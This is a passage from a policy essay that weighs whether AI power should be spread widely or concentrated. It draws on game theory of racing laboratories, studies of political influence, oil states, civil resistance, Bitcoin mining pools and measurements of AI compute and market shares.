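Two equally armed sides can also be in danger if whoever strikes first wins. Nuclear strategists widely credit submarines with stabilising the Cold War, because neither side could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side might then attack for fear that the other was about to, even though neither had gained any weapons.

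Buterin wants to make technology favour defence over attack. His programme, d/acc (defensive acceleration), would prioritise work such as air filtration, early detection of epidemics and software with mathematical proofs of security. Clean air protects people from a released pathogen without anyone having to identify the attacker first, so this kind of defence needs much less surveillance than preventive policing. It also protects people who haven't paid for it, which brings back the free-riding problem Olson described. The programme would therefore need public money or donors, and the defences would have to be in place before an attack.

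Better defences may not make states safer if attack keeps some advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because cheap forces are enough to deter an attack. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. The states do worst in between, where deterrence requires expensive forces and any war is large. This is only one model of wars between states, so it is weak evidence about individual attackers.

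### How careful rivals end up racing

A disaster can also happen while a laboratory is building or testing a system, before anyone attacks. Suppose two laboratories are competing for a prize worth 100 to the one that finishes first. If both work carefully, each has an even chance of winning and there is no danger. If only one hurries, it is sure to finish first, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each laboratory 100. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 20%. Their average results, with the first laboratory's listed first, are:

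| | Second laboratory is careful | Second laboratory hurries |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory is careful | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| First laboratory hurries | 80, −10 | 20, 20 |

The laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by hurrying whatever the other does. Hurrying gets it 80 instead of 50 if the other is careful, and 20 instead of −10 if the other hurries. So both hurry and each gets 20, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful.

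Whether the laboratories are careful depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each would lose more than 400 in it, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. This is somewhat reassuring, since the people running a laboratory presumably value their own lives far more than winning. But if each also sees the other's victory as a loss of 100, perhaps because the other belongs to a hostile country, the loss from the disaster has to exceed 900 to make them careful. Without that hostility, the threshold still rises from 400 to 4,900 if they believe hurrying is a tenth as risky as it really is. Having more laboratories also makes it more likely that at least one will badly misjudge the risk.

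In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that another ten years of study could have settled the matter. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler wouldn't wait.

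Zuckerberg uses similar reasoning about China. He writes that delaying American model releases by even a month could put the country's lead at significant risk. He also says that if American laboratories get more than a few months ahead, it may be safer to take longer to deal with new risks. If he is right about both, close competition leaves little time for safety work, as Bostrom warned. Zuckerberg doesn't weigh this drawback against the benefits of balance. Giving the government early access to models, as he proposes, could help it protect critical systems from outside attacks, but would do less to ensure that the laboratory can control the model.

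Rivals can sometimes escape the dilemma if they meet repeatedly. In the example, a laboratory that hurries while the other is careful gains an extra 30. If the other then hurries in every later round, the first gets 30 less each time than if both were careful. Being careful is therefore worthwhile if each laboratory can see what the other is doing and expects at least one more round of similar importance. A laboratory that thinks the next model will decide the whole contest expects no such later losses, so believing in rapid self-improvement can make a race more dangerous even if the belief is wrong.

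The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, argued that the prisoner's dilemma could defeat sensible proposals to pause or ban dangerous AI. He agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry needs to coordinate, but thought industry coordination might not be enough because countries are also competing. Still, he saw no reason for the United States to rush ahead. He pointed out that atomic bombs have been used in war only when the United States alone had them, and that countries showed restraint after others had them too.

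Nuclear deterrence is probably the best historical evidence that a balance between rivals can prevent catastrophe. But it involved few states, and by 1986 the two largest had about 70,000 warheads between them. Some scholars think avoiding nuclear war took a good deal of luck. The threat of retaliation also deters only deliberate attacks, so it would not prevent a laboratory accident.

### Whether one group should be in charge

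These dangers are the main reason some people would prefer to have one person or a small group control superintelligence. With no rival to outrun, that group could spend ten years on a problem like Teller's. It would also have fewer people to watch. Bostrom concludes that surviving black balls in general would require much stronger policing and global governance, including constant worldwide surveillance in some cases. If giving everyone superintelligence makes that surveillance necessary, whoever runs it might gain the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent.

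A less familiar argument is that a completely secure ruler might be kinder than past rulers were. Many were cruel because they feared being overthrown or wanted other people's labour and land. Others did great harm because nobody told them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, for example, officials exaggerated harvests, and the state took grain from villages that were starving. A ruler with an honest superintelligence and no rivals would have better information and no one to fear, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. On this view, even mild goodwill would be enough for the ruler to treat people well, and there would be a long time to correct early mistakes.

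Zuckerberg objects that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked well historically. King Leopold II of Belgium is a useful case because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he shared power with a parliament. The Congo was his personal possession, and his agents there used extreme violence to make people collect rubber. Since the same man ruled both, his character alone cannot explain the difference.

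A ruler with superintelligence would not need forced labour, as Leopold did to get rubber. Supporters of concentrated control can point to this difference, but such a ruler, like some oil-rich governments, would also have less reason to care what happens to people. He might not get honest advice either, because someone who can choose how an AI behaves might choose one that agrees with him. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. They are also the people most likely to end up running a single project.

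Naam adds that institutions often call a technology dangerous when it mainly threatens them. He cites Pope Alexander VI, who declared in 1501 that full control over printing presses was necessary because they could spread serious evils. Within a few decades, Martin Luther's printed writings had broken the Church's monopoly in Germany. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but unlike a weapon, a pamphlet has to persuade people before it can do much harm.

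Naam would abandon his position if an AI model could pose a material risk of extinction "by itself". That test leaves out much of what Bostrom worries about. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human misuse and competitive deployment as separate from an AI acting on its own, and note that misuse can begin with a system that works as intended. If a person used AI to kill a fifth of the world's population, this would not meet Naam's test, because the AI did not act alone and humanity survived. It would be useful to know how high the risk of such a killing would have to be before he favoured tighter control.

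It may already be too late to concentrate some capabilities. An analysis published by RAND, an American research organisation, argues that open-weight models and millions of agents are already widespread and largely uncontrolled, so rules for the most advanced laboratories cannot deal with all the risks. A single project could restrict future systems, but it couldn't take back copies people have already downloaded.

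Both spreading power and concentrating it can be dangerous even if disaster is unlikely in any given year. A 1% yearly risk that one of a million people causes a catastrophe, or that a single ruler becomes a permanent tyrant, adds up to about 40% over 50 years. One option in between is to give most people AI for law, medicine, business and politics, while a few monitored providers handle the few capabilities that could cause mass destruction, much as Bostrom suggests for DNA synthesis. Somebody would still have to decide which capabilities to restrict, and a government or leading laboratory could use that decision to keep its rivals weak.

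## Historical and statistical studies of political influence

Madison thought a selfish minority would usually lose a vote, while Olson thought an organised minority would often win anyway. Political scientists have tried to find out who was right by comparing what different groups of Americans wanted with what their government then did.

### Whose preferences predict policy

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the 50th percentile of income, whom they called average citizens, and at the 90th, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded which side the main interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

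Each group's preferences predicted policy when Gilens and Page looked at that group alone. They then put all three groups' preferences into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. A larger number in the table means a stronger link with policy.

| | On its own | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
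| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence and got the policies they wanted mainly when richer people wanted them too. Newspapers reported that the study had found the United States to be an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page had not said so.

The influence of average citizens is hard to separate from that of richer ones because the two groups usually want the same policies. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested their method on simulated data. When he set the true effect at about 0.4 for average citizens and 0.76 for elites, the method estimated the citizens' effect at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. He also estimated that a true effect of 0.41 was about 40% as likely as one of 0.03 to produce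 the published numbers. Gilens and Page's study is therefore some evidence that average citizens have less influence than richer ones, but weak evidence that they have none. Its model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, took a simpler approach and counted how often middle-income and rich people disagreed. Majorities of the two groups were on the same side of 89.6% of the proposals and on opposite sides of the other 185.

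| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich against | 20 | 58 |
| Rich in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |

The rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times (47%). The rich were far from dominant, but these totals don't show that both groups had influence, because most proposals fail and the middle more often opposed them. About a third of the 185 proposals passed. If the government had chosen that third at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of the actual result. The rich seem to have had a small advantage, of about 11 policies over 22 years. Branham and colleagues add that small advantages can accumulate, and that poorer people did somewhat worse, mostly because the middle and the rich blocked policies that the poor favoured.

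Gilens had earlier used another method that seemed to confirm the influence of the affluent. He looked only at proposals where two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. This sounds sensible, since proposals that everyone likes equally can't show whom the government listens to. But Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that it creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Four invented proposals show how this can happen:

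| Proposal | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| D | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The rich are keener than the poor on proposals A and B, and the poor are keener on C and D. A has 20 points more support than B in both groups and is 10 points more likely to pass, and the same is true of C over D. But if we look at all four together and consider only the poor's support, their favorite, C, has a 30% chance of passing, while their least favorite, B, has a 40% chance. The poor then appear to have no influence, or even negative influence, while the rich appear to have more than they do within either pair.

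Enns tested whether this could explain Gilens's results by simulating a government that responded equally to both groups, with a true effect of 0.164 for each. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. Enns then corrected for the paradox and simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, and the poor appeared to have influence because their preferences were so similar to those of the affluent. He concluded that the data cannot be used to tell which income group the government follows.

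His argument leaves open why proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass. The cause could be the affluent themselves, business lobbies or politicians' own views. Enns points out that this higher chance of passing doesn't always benefit the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, and a better chance of passing would not have pleased the 83% of affluent people who didn't support it. Political parties may also explain some of the apparent influence of money. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 Senate votes and found that, after accounting for party, the affluent had less influence than earlier work had suggested.

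When Enns treated the public as one group, public support predicted policy at least as well as business groups' positions, and both predicted it better than mass-membership groups' positions. This is more encouraging for the emergent balance claim than the original study, because it suggests that a large, mostly unorganised public can still affect what a government does.

### How well this carries over to AI

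Nobody in these studies was nearly as wealthy as the people who own AI companies. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, and Enns notes that two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might together earn that much. He thinks billionaires probably have undue influence, but this data can't measure it. The data also covers only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, so a little-noticed rule that costs everyone $10 might never appear in it.

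Another difficulty is that much of the middle class's success came from agreeing with the rich. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns argued that policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, even where the two groups' levels of support differ. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens argued that this was not a sufficient defence, and found that affluent people were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this figure came from 5.1% of the data, and that giving the middle class the same success rate would have changed only about 20 outcomes.

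Twenty outcomes may be few enough to ignore while the middle class and the rich want similar things. But AI could give them less in common. If AI profits replaced most wages, people who lived on their shares and people who used to live on their salaries might disagree about nearly every tax. The old data would then be a poor guide, because it contains few cases in which the two groups disagreed.

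### What lobbyists get for their money

Surveys also miss most of what lobbyists work on. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 2,221 important participants on 214 sides of these issues, and followed the issues for about four years.

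Little changed on most of the issues. Whether a side wanted to keep the existing policy was one of the best predictors of its success, and a better one than money. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a university research magazine, that the team was "all shocked" to find no correlation between spending and winning.

Money may still have had an effect. In the contest model used earlier for the lawyer example, two equal sides spend the same amount and each wins half the time, so their spending can't predict the winner, even though either side would lose if it stopped spending. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, also explains that each side in Washington usually included both rich and poor groups, so the richest group often had no advantage over its opponents. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute adds that if both sides have large resources,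 the cost of joining the fight at all must be high.

Another survey, of nearly 800 lobbyists working on 77 issues, suggests that money may help indirectly. According to Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy* (2013), money alone did not make an organisation more successful, but richer organisations used certain tactics more, some of which were associated with success.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) asked how these findings could fit with those of Gilens and Page, who found that the positions of leading interest groups predicted policy quite well. The results may differ partly because Gilens and Page recorded which side a group took, while Baumgartner's team recorded its resources. A politician may listen to a pensioners' association because its members vote, even if it spends little on lobbyists. Gilens and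 Page also found that business groups together had more influence than mass-membership groups, but Bashir points out that the two kinds had about the same influence per group. Business had a larger total effect because the data included more business groups.

That is one of the more hopeful results for supporters of wide access. If the main barriers are the cost of taking part and the small number of citizens' groups, cheap agents could lower the cost and make new groups easier to start. But the sample began with organisations that already had lobbyists, so it would mostly leave out the unemployed people and consumers who, as Olson noted, had never organised. The study therefore can't show how they would do if they did organise.

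The advantage of defending existing policy could also work against ordinary people. Delay helps them when the law already protects them, but where there is no law yet, as with many uses of AI, it helps whoever is already doing what they want to stop. For example, if critics need a new law to stop a company from reading its users' conversations to train its models, the company can continue without winning a vote as long as it can delay that law.

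### Oil and rulers who need fewer taxpayers

Even a government that favours the rich usually needs most citizens to work and pay taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that AI could end this dependence. The closest historical comparison is a government funded mainly by oil.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries whose oil exports were large compared with their economies tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He found some evidence for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people make fewer demands. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without moving many people into the industrial and service jobs where they tend to become educated and organised.

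Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that comparing countries mixes up the effects of oil with the effects of other differences between them. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of oil and produces only $10 billion of everything else. Oil is then half of its economy. If it produced $190 billion of everything else, the same exports would be 5%. A bad government that stopped other industries from growing would therefore make its country look dependent on oil, even if oil played no part in making the government bad.

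Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They generally found that it did not, and in some versions of the analysis, countries became slightly more democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014, in *The Big Oil Change*, that treating the long history as a single period hid a turning point in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil was associated with less democracy after this change. If they are right, whether the ruler controls the income from a valuable resource matters more than whether the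 country has one.

The most useful lesson for AI seems to be that a government that taxed several independent AI companies would be in a different position from one that owned the machines, even if both collected the same amount. The order of events probably matters too. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its voters have kept control over what the government does with the money.

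Oil is only a partial guide to what AI might do. Oil revenue can pay soldiers but can't replace them, so even the richest oil state needs people who will obey orders. AI could also reduce that need, which would make the danger worse than the oil studies suggest. On the other hand, a government can guard the few places where oil is extracted, whereas people can copy an open-weight model. Whether AI income behaves like oil income will depend partly on how much of it comes from scarce machines and how much from software that anyone can run. Until that is clearer, the studies are better evidence that the danger is possible than of how large it is.

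### When large numbers of people refuse to cooperate

People whom rulers depend on can try to bring the government down by refusing to work or obey. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) examines how often this succeeds, using data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

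They thought that nonviolent campaigns did better largely because they attracted more people. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 participants, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. A large and varied crowd can close factories and empty government offices, and it is likely to include relatives of the police. When Serbians forced out Slobodan Milošević in 2000, some police officers ignored orders to fire on the crowd, and one later said he had thought his children might be in it.

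The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. People may turn to violence only after the government has crushed their peaceful protests, in which case the violent campaigns faced harder opponents from the start. The data also leaves out movements that never grew large enough to count as campaigns, so 53% is not the chance of success for someone starting a movement.

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that their success rate had peaked at about 65% in the 1990s but had been under 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Meanwhile, people started more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade in the data.

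Campaigns also became smaller. At their peaks, they involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth also thought that movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations and not enough on strikes and other kinds of non-cooperation, which take longer to organise. Social media helped people gather crowds quickly, but it did less to help them build organisations that could survive arrests or negotiate. It also helped governments identify protesters.

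Chenoweth's evidence can't separate these causes, but it gives reason to doubt that easier organising automatically strengthens the public. Personal agents might do more than social media did. They could help a union plan a strike, arrange food for the strikers and pay their rent from a shared fund. But they would arrive alongside better surveillance. And the campaigns before 2006 succeeded against rulers who still needed workers and soldiers, so their success rate is weak evidence of what would happen to a ruler who needed neither.

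### The open internet

People also expected earlier digital technologies to spread power. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for online freedom, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which described a world that everyone could enter regardless of wealth or military force. Much of this came true. Anyone with a connection could publish to the whole world at almost no cost, using technical standards that no company owned.

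Camera phones have created some real checks on power. In 2020 a teenager used her phone to film a Minneapolis police officer murdering George Floyd. The police had first described his death as a medical incident, and the video helped convict the officer. Thirty years earlier, a bystander would have needed to be carrying a video camera and to persuade a television station to show the tape.

But being able to publish doesn't guarantee an audience. In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Hindman found that a small number of political sites received most of the links and visitors. The way people find sites helps explain this concentration. If they follow links from old sites to new ones, a site with 1,000 links will be found about ten times as often as one with 100 and will gain new links about ten times as fast, so it will stay ahead even though others remain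 free to publish.

Companies could also pay for an advantage. In 2024 an American court found that Google was illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. Google handled nearly 90% of general searches in the United States in 2020, and in 2021 it paid other companies $26.3 billion, largely to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. Users could switch at any time, but most did not. The court acted as a check, but the government did not sue until 2020, when Google had been dominant for well over a decade.

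Zuckerberg's own products combine equal access with unequal control. Billions of people have nearly the same free access to Facebook and Instagram, but Meta decides how their posts are ranked. Someone who dislikes the ranking can leave, but would have to persuade their friends to leave too.

Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, sees two similar possibilities for AI. Open models and many small providers could keep the market competitive, or a few companies with a lead in data could buy up their rivals and take most of the profits. People can switch AI assistants without persuading anyone else to switch, which is an advantage over social media. That advantage will shrink if the old assistant has years of the user's history and the new one has none.

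### Bitcoin and its mining pools

Bitcoin is a useful comparison because its inventor, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, designed it to have no one in charge. In this payment system, computers compete to add each new block of transactions to a shared record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Nakamoto's 2008 paper introducing Bitcoin described this as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote", meaning that influence would depend on computing power, which ordinary people's computers would supply.

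Bitcoin mining soon became too competitive for small miners to work alone. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with a millionth of its computing power would wait an average of 19 years for a reward. Miners therefore joined pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. A member of a pool with 10% of the network's computing power receives a small share of the rewards from about 14 blocks a day. Pools can concentrate control without anyone cheating, because miners prefer a steady income. Specialised chips and cheap electricity gave large operators a further advantage. In 2018 Adem Efe Gencer and colleagues found that the four largest miners or pools controlled over half of Bitcoin's mining power.

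An operator with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power can reverse its own recent payments and block other people's. In June 2014, a mining pool called GHash.io briefly reached that level. Many miners objected and some left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. In 2017, companies and miners representing more than 80% of the computing power agreed to change Bitcoin's rules so that each block could hold more transactions. Many users, who ran their own copies of the software, refused to accept the new blocks, and the organisers gave up.

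Bitcoin is therefore a better precedent for the emergent balance claim than its concentrated mining suggests. Mining power became concentrated, but people could still check it, for reasons that may not hold for AI. Everyone could see roughly how large GHash.io was because the blocks are public, but a laboratory can hide what its machines are doing. Bitcoin users could also reject a block that broke the rules, and miners had little use for coins that nobody would accept. A company that uses AI to design a weapon or win a contract does not need the public to accept its software. Miners who left GHash.io took their machines with them, so the pool lost computing power at once, whereas an AI company that loses customers loses their money but keeps its data centres.

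## Measurements of who controls AI

Bitcoin miners owned their machines, so they could punish a pool by leaving it. Most people who use AI own nothing comparable. How well they could resist a supplier therefore depends on how many companies have the computing power, how good a model they can get elsewhere, and what they can take with them if they leave. Researchers have measured the first two fairly well.

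### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Most of the other 29% isn't owned by the public either, since it includes compute owned by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms.

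Many AI laboratories use chips that belong to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its estimates for December 2025 are fairly uncertain:

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
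| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The largest user had less than three times as much compute as the fifth-largest, which is a good sign for balance among laboratories. Epoch AI also thinks the five together probably had less than half of the world's compute. It estimates that Google's and Meta's laboratories together had about 15%, which would make OpenAI's share roughly a tenth. With a tenth, OpenAI would still need the ninefold efficiency lead from the earlier example to match everyone else combined.

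The companies also depend on one another. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, and SpaceX rents chips to both. No single owner can easily shut down a laboratory that rents from several, but a newcomer may have to rent from companies that would prefer it to fail.

The difference between a laboratory and one of its users is much larger. Epoch reports that OpenAI serves around a billion people and that in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and serving its products. An even split of 1.74 million chips would give OpenAI's researchers 870,000 chips all day. The other 870,000, divided equally among a billion people, would give each person about 75 seconds of one chip per day. Free users probably get less, because businesses and subscribers use much of that compute.

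New competitors also need more money each year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### How close the rival models are

Models are much closer in capability than one might expect from those sums. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch counts 17 more models that took the lead by June 2026, typically for about seven weeks each.

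The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro gave way to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5 Pro. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI seems to have led from June 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But OpenAI's lead was often tiny. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. That difference is well within the margin of error, so a customer who left OpenAI would have lost very little.

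Open-weight models give users more control than closed ones, because nobody can withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded. The best open-weight models are also close enough to the best closed models for most everyday work. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had been four months behind on average since January.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on another index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by June the best closed model had reached 60. *How far behind are open models?* also argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a measured lag of four months is closer to eight.

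Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, where a balance between attackers and defenders matters a great deal. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, depending on the test. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October 2026.

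The public also depends heavily on Chinese companies for an alternative to the American laboratories. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, while many of the strongest open-weight models in mid-2026 came from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They might stop giving away their best models, either to make more money or because their government told them to. People could keep the copies they had, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

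Falling prices are more encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. In the example of the $10 rule, AI cut the cost of an objection from $50 to $1. At these rates, a 50-fold drop like that would take about 7 to 21 months.

This evidence suggests that good general-purpose AI is already widely available to people who can get online. It is less clear whether this access is enough for them to check powerful opponents. For example, a tenant using last year's model at a hundredth of the price can get much better legal help than before, but the landlord may be using this year's model.

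### Three suppliers for most businesses

A model that anyone can download may still have few users. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers on how much of their AI work used each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI applications and compared the results with published financial figures.

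By one estimate, Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21% of what businesses spent on language models through programming interfaces, which let a company's software send requests directly to a model. Together, the three companies received 88%. Meta's open-weight Llama models, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the other 12%.

The sum of squared shares from the yard-sale proof, with each share written as a percentage, is known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. For the top three suppliers, it comes to

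40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds 144 if one company holds all of it and almost nothing if hundreds of companies share it, so the index is between 2,770 and 2,914. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index shows that this market is about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal suppliers.

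Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that OpenAI had about 56% of spending. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% at the end of 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, and Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Dataconomy. Each firm's survey put its own investment in first place, but the three companies' combined share was nearly the same, at 88% in Menlo's survey and 89% in Andreessen Horowitz's. The index is much higher on Andreessen Horowitz's figures, at 3,457 or more, because OpenAI has over half of the market.

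Tully and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years. Business customers can evidently leave a supplier, and many have. But the combined share of the same three companies rose from 69% to 88% over that period, so smaller suppliers also lost share. These figures cover only businesses that already pay for AI, and households may be slower to compare suppliers and switch.

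### What selected institutions get

The models compared so far are ones the public can buy or download, but some institutions get access to capabilities that the public doesn't. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic also released its models in pairs, with Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for selected institutions. Partners in its Project Glasswing had used an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos.

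There is a good case for giving defenders this head start. A hospital is safer if the company that makes its software can find and fix flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. Open models trail those on public sale by six or seven months, and defenders may get longer than that if the restricted models are even slightly ahead of the ones on public sale.

When a developer gives defenders early access to a model, it decides who counts as a defender. A small software company or an opposition party may need protection as much as a bank does but have no contacts at Anthropic or OpenAI. Emergent balance relies on people having the tools to resist institutions they distrust, and early access gives some of those institutions better tools first. Developers could reduce favouritism by publishing their criteria for access and letting an outside body hear appeals, but this would be a designed check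 rather than an emergent one, and somebody would have to enforce it.

Access would also depend on price in Meta's proposed auction for extra compute. Suppose that 200 tenants and their landlord all want the last available block of compute before a hearing. Winning is worth $500 to each tenant and $50,000 to the landlord. The tenants together have $100,000 at stake, so they could outbid the landlord if they pooled their money. If each bids alone, the landlord gets the compute for just over $500. The auction would therefore favour better-organised bidders as well as richer ones.

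An auction has one advantage over a list of approved institutions in that nobody has to approve of the bidder. A well-funded union could buy compute to use against a company that the AI laboratory likes. Meta could keep some of this advantage and still help poorer users by capping how much any one buyer can win, although large buyers might evade the cap by bidding under several names.

### Rivalry among suppliers and control by users

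Market shares and changes in the lead show how much suppliers compete, but not how much control users have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that someone can have control at one level and lack it at another. For example, a tenant who tells an AI agent to contest a rent increase controls that task, as long as the agent does it well, but the company running the agent can still refuse the task or withdraw the agent later.

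How much of this higher-level control a user has depends largely on where the model runs:

| How someone uses AI | Who can change the model | Who can cut the user off | Distance from the best public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account with a hosted service | The developer | The developer | None |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | The user | The cloud company, though the user can move | About four months |
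| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | The user | Nobody | Up to a year |

Competition among AI developers is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to have control over the models they use. Ten hosted services could compete fiercely while each kept the right to change its model without notice. If one developer instead published an open-weight model so good that everyone used it, that developer would have no serious rival, but users could still alter their copies and keep them.

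Competition can lead suppliers to give users more control, but only if users notice what is wrong. Krier's hope that competition will drive out disloyal agents depends on the same condition. Users can compare prices and speed much more easily than loyalty, so competition puts more pressure on suppliers to lower prices and increase speed than to make agents loyal.

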